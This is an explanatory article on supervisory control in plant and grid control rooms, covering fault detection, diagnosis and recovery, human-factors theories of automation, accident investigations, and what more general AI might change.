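# AI in control rooms: situation awareness, fault detection, diagnosis and recovery in plants and power grids

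## What operators in a control room do

Power stations, chemical plants and electricity grids run largely under automatic control. Computers read the sensors, hold temperatures, pressures and voltages near their targets, and disconnect equipment when a reading crosses a fixed limit. A small crew of operators supervises the plant or grid from a control room. They set the targets, notice when something departs from normal, work out why, and restore a safe state. Engineers call this supervisory control. Researchers have tried for decades to write software that helps with this work or takes it over, and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) have revived the effort. How much of the job such software could do depends on what the job involves, and very little of it is visible when operations are normal.

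### Two kinds of control room

The control room of a chemical plant or power station typically has a few operators and a shift supervisor. Each operator has a bank of screens and is responsible for one section of the plant. The screens belong to the control system, which plant engineers often call a distributed control system (DCS). They show drawings of the vessels and pipes with live readings, graphs of the past few hours, and a list of active alarms. Outside, field operators with radios read local gauges, listen to pumps and turn the valves that have no motor. An operator at the desk can change a setpoint (the target value of an automatic controller), switch a controller to manual and position its valve directly, start or stop a pump, or shut a unit down. Operators need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who ran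 a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it.

Grid operators sit much further from their equipment. The United States has about 140 transmission control centres, counting backups, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Their control system combines SCADA, which collects readings and sends commands, with an energy management system (EMS), which analyses the readings.

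Much of what a grid operator sees is calculated. Some measurements are missing, late or wrong, so a program called a state estimator fits the readings to a model of the network and estimates the most plausible voltages and flows, typically within 60 seconds. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a line appears to carry 58 megawatts while the circuit breakers connecting it appear to be open, so either the meter or the breaker status is wrong. Operators can open and close breakers remotely, adjust transformers, order power stations to raise or lower their output and, as a last resort, cut off customers. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki divides their work into scheduling a day ahead, dispatching power during the day, and emergency operation.

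### The layers beneath the operator

The lowest layer is regulation of single quantities. A controller measures one quantity, compares it with the setpoint and moves one valve or heater to shrink the difference. A common type, the PI (proportional-integral) controller, works by this rule:

valve opening = usual opening + (gain × present error) + (running sum of past errors, scaled)

The running sum keeps changing as long as any error remains. The valve therefore keeps moving until the quantity is back on target or the valve can move no further.

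Take an invented tank with round numbers. It can hold 100 cubic metres of solvent. A pump sends 100 cubic metres an hour to the next unit, and a flow controller keeps that rate steady. A level controller works the inlet valve and keeps 60 cubic metres in the tank. The valve normally stands 80% open; fully open, it would pass 125 cubic metres an hour. Now a seam splits and 10 cubic metres an hour run out onto the ground. The balance for the tank is

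change in contents = inflow − outflow − leak

The leak makes the level dip, and the controller opens the inlet valve, which settles at 88%. Inflow then equals outflow plus the leak, at 110, and the level returns to exactly 60. Over a twelve-hour shift the tank leaks 120 cubic metres, more than it can hold, while the level reading looks normal.

Bainbridge described this effect in 1983, writing that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change it causes, until the trend is beyond control. This also happens in a simulated reactor in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026). Dirt slowly builds up on the heat-transfer surfaces, and the cooling valve opens further and further to hold the temperature. Once the valve is fully open, cooling alone is no longer enough, and somebody has to reduce the flow into the reactor.

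The protection system, the layer above regulation, is separate equipment that acts when a fixed limit is crossed. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated plant that has all the layers on a small scale. Its reactor and distillation column make about four tonnes of acetone an hour, with eight controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks (protective rules). The column normally runs at 1.0 bar. At 1.35 bar an interlock stops the feed, the reactor heating and the steam, and opens the cooling water fully. The interlocks take their readings independently of the controllers, so a faulty sensor that disrupts a controller does not affect them. An interlock can still have no effect, for instance when it commands a vent to open and the vent is stuck.

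Alarms exist because a plant has far too many parameters for people to watch, according to *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), which covers a particle accelerator's control room. Designers usually set an alarm limit short of the corresponding protective limit to give the operator time to act. The invented tank has a low-level alarm at 40 cubic metres, and at 20 the protection system stops the outlet pump to keep the pump from running dry. An alarm doesn't change anything in the process, so someone must decide what it means and what to do.

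Written procedures help with that decision by listing steps, such as starting a second pump if the first fails and then checking a pressure. They work when the operator has picked the right procedure and its writers foresaw the event. Bainbridge pointed out that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions but then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

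Regulation and protection are already fully automatic, as are some fixed sequences, such as shutdown. Alarms sound automatically, but the operator must then choose a remedy. Vyas and Mercangöz tested what happens when nobody does. They simulated 20 fault scenarios with only the automatic layers at work, and 18 ended in a plant stop. That proportion is no guide to real plants, because they chose the scenarios themselves and counted a run as a stop if the simulation broke down. Some of the faults had simple remedies, though. In one, a feed pump trips and an identical standby pump is available, but no automatic layer starts it. Many real plants do start standby pumps automatically, which suggests that the boundary between the operator and the automation is partly a design decision. Operators also make most of the decisions on power grids, and *Digital Twin + AI*, from the US national energy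 laboratory NREL, attributes this to the limits of current hardware and software.

### Awareness, detection, diagnosis, recovery

An operator needs situation awareness before acting. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in the 1990s, with three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next.

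At the leaking tank, the operator first has to perceive an inflow of 110 cubic metres an hour, an outflow of 100, a valve at 88% and a level of 60. None of these is alarming by itself. Understanding means combining them. Ten cubic metres an hour more flows in than out, yet the level isn't rising, so either liquid is escaping or an instrument is wrong. Foreseeing means noticing that the inlet valve can supply only another 15 cubic metres an hour, so the level will start to fall if the leak grows by more than that. Meanwhile, solvent is collecting somewhere and may ignite.

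The work itself divides into three tasks. Detection is noticing that a fault is present, and here the gap between the two flows is enough. Diagnosis is working out which fault it is, where it is and what caused it. This is harder, because different faults can leave the same traces:

| Cause | Inflow reading (m³/h) | Outflow reading (m³/h) | Inlet valve | Level (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 100 | 100 | 80% | 60 |
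| Leak of 10 m³/h | 110 | 100 | 88% | 60 |
| Inflow meter reads 10% high | 110 | 100 | 80% | 60 |
| Outflow meter reads 9% low | 110 | 100 | 88% | 60 |
| Supply pressure drops | 100 | 100 | 88% | 60 |

The valve position rules out a bad inflow meter but not a bad outflow meter. If the outflow meter read low, the flow controller would pump harder, and the tank would really be sending out 110. *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines* (2014) addresses the same ambiguity, since either a leak or a faulty flowmeter makes inflow minus outflow differ from zero. With three such balance checks, the method can tell leaks from meter faults, but only by assuming that there is a single fault.

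An operator could also test for a leak by shutting the inlet and stopping the pump for six minutes, because a sound tank would hold its level and this one would lose a cubic metre. Or a field operator could go and look at the tank.

Recovery is choosing and carrying out the actions that return the system to a safe or normal state. For the tank, that probably means closing the inlet, pumping the remaining solvent into an intact vessel, and keeping people and sparks away. It also means warning whoever runs the next unit, which is about to lose its feed. If the outflow meter was actually at fault, these actions interrupt production unnecessarily, so recovering well depends heavily on the diagnosis.

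Choi and colleagues break a grid operator's decision into eight steps that cover the same tasks. The operator collects the measurement, judges whether it is high or low, compares it with what should be happening, and considers what will happen if the abnormal condition persists. The operator then finds a procedure, weighs the options and other operators' recommendations, issues instructions, and checks whether they worked.

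### Where a simple alarm fails

A low-level alarm, the obvious safeguard against a leaking tank, never sounds for the first leak. If the split then widens and the leak reaches 55 cubic metres an hour, the inlet valve opens fully, but inflow peaks at 125 and the tank loses 30 cubic metres an hour. The alarm sounds after 40 minutes. It indicates a low level, which an operator in a hurry could read as a shortage of feed.

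If nobody acts, the protection system stops the outlet pump 40 minutes later. The tank then has an inflow of 125 and loses only 55, so it refills and the low-level alarm clears. After about another half an hour, the level is back at 60 and the controller has throttled the inlet to match the leak. Each automatic part has worked as designed, but all the liquid entering the tank leaves through the hole.

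An alarm on the valve position would catch the small leak, but it would also sound whenever supply pressure dropped or production rose. An alarm on the difference between inflow and outflow is more specific, though it would also sound for meter faults and during every deliberate refilling. An engineer can add either alarm once somebody has thought of the leak. Nobody can design an alarm for a combination they haven't thought of, which is one reason for statistical fault detection, in which software learns the normal relationships among many readings. Vyas and Mercangöz feed their monitor the outputs of the eight controllers as well as 34 process measurements, so that it can detect when a controller is compensating even if the quantity it controls looks normal.

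Their plant includes a leak of this kind in the drum that collects condensed liquid at the top of the column. The controller holds the drum's level by cutting the flow of product out of it, which is normally 73 kilomoles an hour, but the leak drains 100. Even with the product flow at zero and the return flow to the column at its normal rate, the drum loses about 27 kilomoles an hour. From any permitted starting level, it would reach its protective limit within little more than an hour.

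### Alarm floods

The opposite failure is too many alarms. One fault can set off dozens because a stopped pump, for example, disturbs flows, levels and temperatures downstream. The current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), describes the operator's role as detecting, diagnosing and responding, and treats alarm floods as one measure of alarm system performance. A flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can effectively manage them. The working threshold is more than ten new alarms in ten minutes, and the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* defines the flood as lasting until a ten-minute interval brings fewer than five.

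That threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes, or 60 an hour, is high. ISA, the American automation society whose standard was the basis for the international one, regards fewer than six alarms an hour as very likely acceptable, about 12 as the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 as very likely too demanding, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees with these numbers. According to Chemical Engineering, operators can keep up with 60 an hour for short periods if the alarms are simple.

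Average alarm rates can hide floods of alarms. ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries* shows half a year of records from a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes but had floods of more than 100 in ten minutes. On the grid, Choi and colleagues used the number of network components, rather than alarm counts, to estimate that Texas transmission operators get about 1,000 alarms on an average day and could have faced more than 100,000 a day during the winter storm of February 2021. That is roughly 700 every ten minutes, shared among the people in the room. Even in a flood a tenth that size, operators would not have time to read every alarm and could miss a low-level alarm from a leaking tank.

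### The loss of any one element

Grid operators must also keep the grid able, at all times, to survive the loss of any single element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator, without overloading what remains. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in the grid. Most plants have no close equivalent.

Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 60. Nothing is overloaded and no equipment is faulty. But if one line trips, its power shifts to the other, which then has to carry 120. That line may overheat and trip too, shifting the power to lines further away. To prevent this, the operator has to reduce the combined flow to 100 megawatts beforehand, usually by having one power station produce less and another more. This costs money every hour, even though neither line will probably trip.

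Operators cannot find such cases by looking at meters. Contingency analysis software takes the state estimator's picture of the grid, removes each element in turn, recalculates the flows, and lists the losses that would cause trouble. This automates foreseeing, the third level of Endsley's model, and the results are only as accurate as the estimate the software starts from. When an element does fail, the rule applies again to the weakened grid, and operators generally have about half an hour or less to adjust the grid so that it could survive the next loss.

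### Milliseconds, minutes, hours

When lightning strikes a power line, relays detect the short circuit within milliseconds and circuit breakers isolate the line in about a tenth of a second, without any action by an operator. Bainbridge argued that the choice between automatic and manual response depends on how long the process can be left alone. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

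Those minutes are left to the operator, who has less usable time than it seems. Operators spend some of it working out again what the process is doing, especially if they have only been monitoring and have lost touch with it (the out-of-the-loop problem). They also have to wait for the process to respond. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the controlled quantities took between 8 and 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change, so an operator who corrects the wrong thing may not find out for a quarter of an hour.

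Restoration takes hours, sometimes days. A plant that has tripped must be inspected and then restarted unit by unit in a fixed order. After a blackout, grid operators begin with the few power stations that can start without outside power, then energise lines outward from them one at a time. They reconnect customers in small blocks and wait after each for the frequency to steady, because reconnecting too large a block can trip the generators they have just started.

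## Theories of why supervision stayed with people

Automatic equipment handles whatever happens within seconds and leaves the slower, less predictable work to operators. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known explanation, that engineers automate what they can specify in advance and people do the rest. A more prosaic explanation is that money, old equipment and the law stand in the way of further automation. The difference matters because better AI would remove the need to specify the work in advance, but not necessarily the other obstacles.

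### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge was writing about designers who regarded the operator as unreliable and inefficient and wanted to eliminate the job. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify.
2. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, along with the job of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
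3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People acquire and keep all of these by controlling the process, so operators who only monitor it lose them.
5. People cannot watch attentively for events that almost never happen.

Automation therefore leaves operators with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice they need for it.

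The loss of manual skill shows up when an operator moves a process to a new level. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Timing fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years only monitoring may make the process swing after taking over, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.

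Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and forget what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Most of those operators have since retired.

She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Plants therefore have to rely on alarms, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system is broken. Some plants make operators write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

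Competence is also a problem, because companies install a computer to control the process better than a person would, then ask a person to check it. The computer processes more factors, and processes them faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Human judgement is a weak basis for overruling those decisions if it was too poor to make them.

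Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, if that wasn't possible, having them practise on simulators. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Only the claims about designers explain why supervision stayed with people. The claims about fading skill and attention explain why it often goes badly, and an engineer who accepted those could conclude that the operator should be removed.

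### Rasmussen's three levels

In the same year, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation of why some tasks resist specification. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs no conscious attention, such as handwriting. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person then sets an explicit goal, reasons from an understanding of how the system works, and tries out plans mentally before acting.

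Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. An operator holding the flow at its setpoint treats the reading as a continuous signal and corrects any deviation. If the meter still shows a flow when the valve is closed, the operator follows a familiar rule and recalibrates the meter. If the reading persists after recalibration, no familiar rule applies, and the operator has to work out what could physically produce it, such as a leak.

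An unforeseen fault requires this last kind of thinking because rules tie actions to situations people recognise, and nobody has met this one before. Either no rule exists or a familiar one seems to fit but is wrong. Rasmussen quoted operators from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One had thought a high water level meant too much water in the system, because the emergency procedure led him to. Another described how the crew searched for the right procedure when nobody had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen pointed out how hard it is to stop searching for a rule that doesn't exist.

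He also described the reasoning itself, using recordings of people who talked through their work in computer maintenance and process control. They moved between levels of description: the system's purpose at the top, then flows of mass and energy, control loops, individual equipment and, at the bottom, physical form. In the leaking tank, the purpose is to feed the next unit. The mismatch appears at the level of mass flow, where more goes in than comes out, and its cause is a split seam at the physical level. An alarm limit on a single reading does not represent these connections.

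People are not especially good at this reasoning. According to Rasmussen, they can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, prefer chains of simple steps, and rarely go back to try another line of thought. His theory explains why the work needs reasoning, but it would justify leaving the work to people only while software cannot reason.

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) applied Rasmussen's levels to the automation itself. A controller that tracks a setpoint works at the skill-based level, and logic of the form "if these conditions hold, do this" works at the rule-based level. The paper found nothing in the systems of the time that matched the knowledge-based level, and said that AI was not really aware of context or goals. This is a fair description of controllers and interlocks, but it fits recent language models much less well,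 since they can use general knowledge of physics and equipment to work on problems for which nobody wrote a rule. Only tests can show how dependably they can do so with a live plant.

### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders among others, concluded that experts in an emergency usually rely on recognition rather than reasoning from first principles, although Rasmussen's account might suggest otherwise. In his model of recognition-primed decisions (Klein, 1993, in *Decision Making in Action*), an experienced person recognises the situation as a familiar type. Recognition brings expectations about what will happen next, a sense of which cues matter and which goals are realistic, and a typical course of action. The person imagines carrying out that action and, if it seems likely to work, does it without comparing alternatives. If not, they adjust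 it or think of another. When events violate their expectations, they reconsider what kind of situation it is.

An operator who has dealt with leaks might see the tank's inlet valve at 88% during normal production and send someone to look before working out any balance. Less familiar cases take longer. In the same volume, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie propose that people sometimes build a plausible explanation from the available information and then base their decision on it.

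Experience of this kind is hard to write down, which gives designers another reason to leave decisions with the people who have it. But machine learning is good at finding patterns in past cases if there are enough of them, so this argument was already weakening before language models arrived. Recognition also misleads operators when a new fault resembles an old one, as happened with the high water level at Three Mile Island. And operators need to handle many cases to learn to recognize faults, but they get few when automation works well.

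### Grading automation by stage

A plant can gather its data automatically and leave every decision to a person, so a single rating can't describe how automated it is. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating the automation of four stages of work separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

Their scale for decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person at all. The four control-room tasks fit the stages as follows, for a typical plant or grid:

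| Task | Stage | What equipment usually does | What usually stays with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Gathering and analysing | Reads sensors; on grids, also estimates the present state and the effect of losing each element | Combines readings into one account; in plants, also foresees what comes next |
| Detection | Analysing | Compares readings with alarm limits | Notices odd combinations that no alarm covers |
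| Diagnosis | Analysing | Checks some instruments for errors | Works out the cause and its location |
| Recovery | Deciding and acting | Shuts down at fixed limits; moves motorised valves and breakers on command | Chooses the remedy; sends people to valves without motors |

Gathering information is the most automated stage, and acting is automated wherever there is a motor to do it. Deciding what to do is less automated, and so is analysis, where the causes have to be worked out. The exception is a protection system, which decides and acts at about level 7, but only on conditions that an engineer set beforehand.

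The scheme describes control rooms well but has a weaker record of predicting how operators will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic process-control simulators, wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions of such models and real-life observations. They agreed with fellow researcher David Kaber that more than human information processing is involved.

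### Out of the loop

In the 1990s, researchers began running experiments on the loss of awareness that Bainbridge described, which they called the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system (software that applies stored rules) to help with it, then made the system fail. They compared five arrangements, in which people did the task by hand, received advice, approved the system's choices, could veto them, or had no part in the decision. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. According to MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of automation in aviation, the share of correct responses was highest with manual control and lowest with full automation.

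Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lapses of attention, complacency and changes in the feedback people receive. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, better displays alone may not solve the problem, and keeping people involved in decisions should help.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber varied the arrangement further with thirty people in a simulated control task. Automating the execution of actions helped most while everything worked, but people recovered less well after a failure when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. Both experiments used simplified tasks, and researchers who have run tests in full-scale simulators disagree about how far the results apply to experienced crews.

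### Automation bias

Even an alert, skilled operator can defer to a machine that is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This can lead people to miss something or to do the wrong thing. If diagnostic software monitoring the leaking tank gives no warning, the operator may leave the ten-cubic-metre mismatch unexamined. If the software wrongly attributes the mismatch to the outflow meter, the operator may order a recalibration while solvent runs onto the ground.

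Distrust also causes problems. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer too.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in tasks that involved decisions. Adding the person lowered performance when the AI was better than the person, but the combination gained when the AI was not better. The survey wasn't about control rooms, whose operators have more training than most experimental subjects and can often check a diagnosis against the plant. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a person's approval makes a good system safer.

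### Elementary and systemic failures

In experiments on how people take over from automation, the automation often fails by simply stopping. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that this view of failure is too narrow. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sets out the resulting classification.

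In an elementary failure, the automatic system itself produces wrong output or none, because of a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power. If the processor running the tank's level controller crashes, the inlet valve stops responding to the level.

In a systemic failure, each automatic part works as designed, but the combination of parts, or their inputs, leads to a bad result. Skraaning's example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. As van Paassen and colleagues describe it, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time whenever the autopilot was off, the flaps were in and a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. MCAS was working as designed on a wrong sensor reading. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching the same input would have noticed that the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally despite a continuous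 stall indication, and would have suspected the sensor.

Automatic systems can also work against each other. In a Turkish Airlines crash that van Paassen and colleagues cite, the automatic throttle cut power because it had wrongly entered a landing mode, while the autopilot kept flying the approach. The leaking tank is another example, since its controller hides the leak. Skraaning lists breakdowns between operators and automation separately, such as when a system enters a mode that its operators don't expect.

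This distinction matters for supervision because equipment can often report its own elementary failures. For example, a controller can raise an alarm when its processor stops. In a systemic failure, no part has a fault to report, so somebody must compare what the automation is doing with what the plant is supposed to do. Adding layers of automation creates more combinations, and Skraaning warns that it may increase the risk of systemic failures. His group set out to test, in a nuclear simulator, the assumption that operators are good at catching them.

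### Rare faults, old plants and the law

The rival explanation is based on practical obstacles to automation rather than on how people reason. Serious faults are rare, so automating the response to them saves little labour, and software has few examples to learn from. Plants run for decades with valves that have no motors and control systems that predate modern software. Nuclear power has automated much more slowly than aviation over the past thirty years, partly because few new plants have been built and partly because owners hesitate to replace a proven arrangement without a measured safety benefit. Bainbridge herself expected people to remain because the value of the product sometimes doesn't justify the cost of automation, and because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

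Another possible explanation is the law. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of certain AI systems, and nuclear regulators license individual operators. Wilson and colleagues object that such rules tend to assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they are right, a legal requirement can keep a person in the control room whether or not that improves the outcome.

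Some tasks probably stay with operators because of cost or habit. For example, it is easy to specify that a standby pump should start when the main pump trips, so an owner who leaves that step to operators probably does so for one of those reasons.

But rarity alone doesn't prevent automation. Engineers have automated emergency cooling in nuclear plants for pipe breaks that most reactors will never have, because they could specify in advance what the equipment should do. Rarity is a much greater obstacle to software that learns from examples, and to anyone who wants proof that software works. Suppose fifty similar plants each have one serious fault every ten years, which makes five a year in all. Software that misses one fault in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right:

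0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To be 95% confident that the software does better than that, engineers would need to see about 300 correct diagnoses in a row, which would take sixty years at five faults a year. Simulators can supply cases much faster, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, as Bainbridge noted of operator training.

Cost, age and law probably explain why some foreseeable tasks are still manual, and the difficulty of specifying unforeseen tasks in advance probably explains why people still handle those.

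### What more general AI changes

Bainbridge's claim that people are left with the tasks designers cannot specify assumes that software handles only foreseen cases. The same assumption underlies the idea that knowledge-based behaviour belongs to people and the argument that supervision takes experience nobody can write down. An AI model that can read the plant's drawings and reason about an unfamiliar fault doesn't require a designer to have foreseen that fault. Scarce fault data also matter less when the model being trained has already learned how pumps and valves work in general.

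Operators' skills fade and their attention lapses however good the automation is, and both problems get worse as it improves because operators intervene less often. Automation bias may also grow, since people have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. These arguments about human limits are objections to using a person as a rarely needed backup. They would no longer apply if AI could do the whole job, including recovering from its own failures, but they still apply when a company automates nearly everything and leaves the rest to an operator.

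Systemic failures fall in between. A capable AI system could compare readings across the whole plant and detect that a controller is masking a leak. But once it moves equipment itself, it becomes another automatic part that can act on bad inputs. It also can't tell from the tank's readings alone whether the tank has a leak or a bad outflow meter. It would need the authority to run a test, or someone would have to go and look.

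Even if a general model can learn without examples of serious faults, engineers still need those examples to measure how often it is wrong. Replacing hand-operated valves still costs money, and any law that requires a licensed person in the control room applies until legislators or regulators change it.

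## What investigations of plant accidents show

Bainbridge and Rasmussen expected operators to struggle most with faults that nobody had prepared them for. The most detailed records of real crews facing such faults come from official accident investigations, which combine computer logs with interviews and can often time events to the second. Researchers can also use these records to examine whether diagnostic software, given the same instruments, could have found the fault, and whether anyone had listed it beforehand.

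Two of the best-documented cases occurred at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, nuclear plants with reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. In these plants, water under high pressure carries heat from the reactor core to two steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with a cushion of steam above the water, keeps the pressure steady. If the feedwater stops, the protection system soon shuts the reactor down, but the fuel still gives off several per cent of its full heat at first. Unless the steam generators carry that heat away, the reactor's own cooling water heats up and escapes through relief valves.

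### Three Mile Island, 1979

The feedwater pumps at the second Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania stopped just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the plant at 97% power. Pressure in the reactor system rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have. The reactor shut down and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

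The valve's indicator light on the control panel showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut.

About two minutes after the turbine stopped, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps. By then the operators were watching the water level rise in the pressurizer. Their training had taught them to keep that level within limits, because a system full of water has no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water and cut the injection from 1,000 US gallons a minute to less than 100. In fact the reactor was running short of water. Water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve.

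The commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. They did not, and the metal cladding on 90% of the fuel rods failed.

The control room made the mistake easier to make. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms had always been lit, even on ordinary days. The crew also took eight minutes to notice that two closed valves were blocking the emergency feedwater. A maintenance tag covered one valve's indicator light.

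A diagnostic program would have had plenty of evidence. Coolant pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose, water was collecting in the reactor building, and the pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Primary System Behavior from Four to Twenty Hundred* later used the pressure in the reactor building and the temperature alarms on that pipe to infer when the operators had opened and closed the block valve, a backup valve that can isolate the relief valve. Software could have drawn similar inferences during the accident.

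The evidence was less clear at the time, though. The relief valve had already been leaking before the accident, so the crew was used to the pipe being hot. Several instruments went off scale, and none measured the water level in the reactor itself, which was the most important reading. A program that accepted the indicator light as the valve's position would have ruled out the correct diagnosis at the start, unless its designers had programmed in what the light was wired to.

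The type of fault at Three Mile Island was known before the accident. A large government study of reactor risk in 1974 had covered leaks of this size and found them much more likely than the big pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. The commission noted that, by the study's figures, American plants had been running long enough that an accident like this one should have been expected. The same valve failure had happened at Davis-Besse in September 1977, where the operators also interfered with the injection pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. In the following months, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, another at the Tennessee Valley Authority and an official at the NRC each spotted the danger, but nobody passed their warnings on to the plants. The Three Mile Island procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that water would keep escaping until somebody closed the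 block valve.

The fault at Three Mile Island was new to the crew, who had to reason about it without a rule, although others in the industry already knew of it. Someone compiling a fault library for a diagnostic program in 1978 could have included it if they had seen the relevant memos. The accident is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the theory that people supervise plants because designers cannot foresee every fault.

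### Milford Haven, 1994

The crew at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but settled on the wrong explanation. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators spent hours on other problems and never found the critical fault.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Operators shut down most of the neighbouring units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. The disturbance upset the flows through the cracker, and a control valve closed at the outlet of a column that separates butane from petrol. When liquid began entering the column again, the valve stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open.

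The column filled up, and its relief valves discharged into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The drum that catches liquid before the gas reaches the flame also overfilled, and liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe not designed for it. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. They exploded at 13:23, about five hours after the trouble began. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

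In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have faced more than twelve times the rate that counts as an alarm flood. Priority levels were little help in choosing which to handle first, because 87% of the 2,040 alarms were high priority.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, partly blames the screens, which gave no overview of the process. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Those attempts make more sense if the operators believed the screens, which showed a disturbed unit with an open outlet valve.

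A mass balance, the same check that exposes the leaking tank, could have exposed the fault. Liquid was going into the column and none was coming out, whatever the valve indicator showed. The investigators recommended that displays include mass balances where appropriate. Software can calculate them continuously, even during a burst of 275 alarms.

It would have been less able to identify which imbalance mattered. The storm had disturbed many parts of the plant at once, so levels and flows were out of balance throughout the unit. A method that assumes a single fault, like the pipeline method that distinguishes leaks from bad meters, would be unreliable here.

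The fault was an ordinary one. In routine hazard studies, chemical engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe and consider what happens if there is too much flow, too little or none, and a shut outlet is a standard cause of no flow. But nobody had assessed a later modification to the plant, which reduced how fast the flare drum could be emptied. A fault list drawn up for the original design would have included the shut valve but underestimated its consequences.

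### Davis-Besse, 1985

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all its feedwater eight years after its relief valve first stuck open. The crew restored it in about 12 minutes, mostly by running to the equipment. The times in the table come from the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), which a four-person team wrote within weeks of the event.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened in the plant | What the operators believed and did |
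|---|---|---|
| 1:35:00 | One of the two main feedwater pumps stops | They speed up the other pump and try to hold the reactor pressure down |
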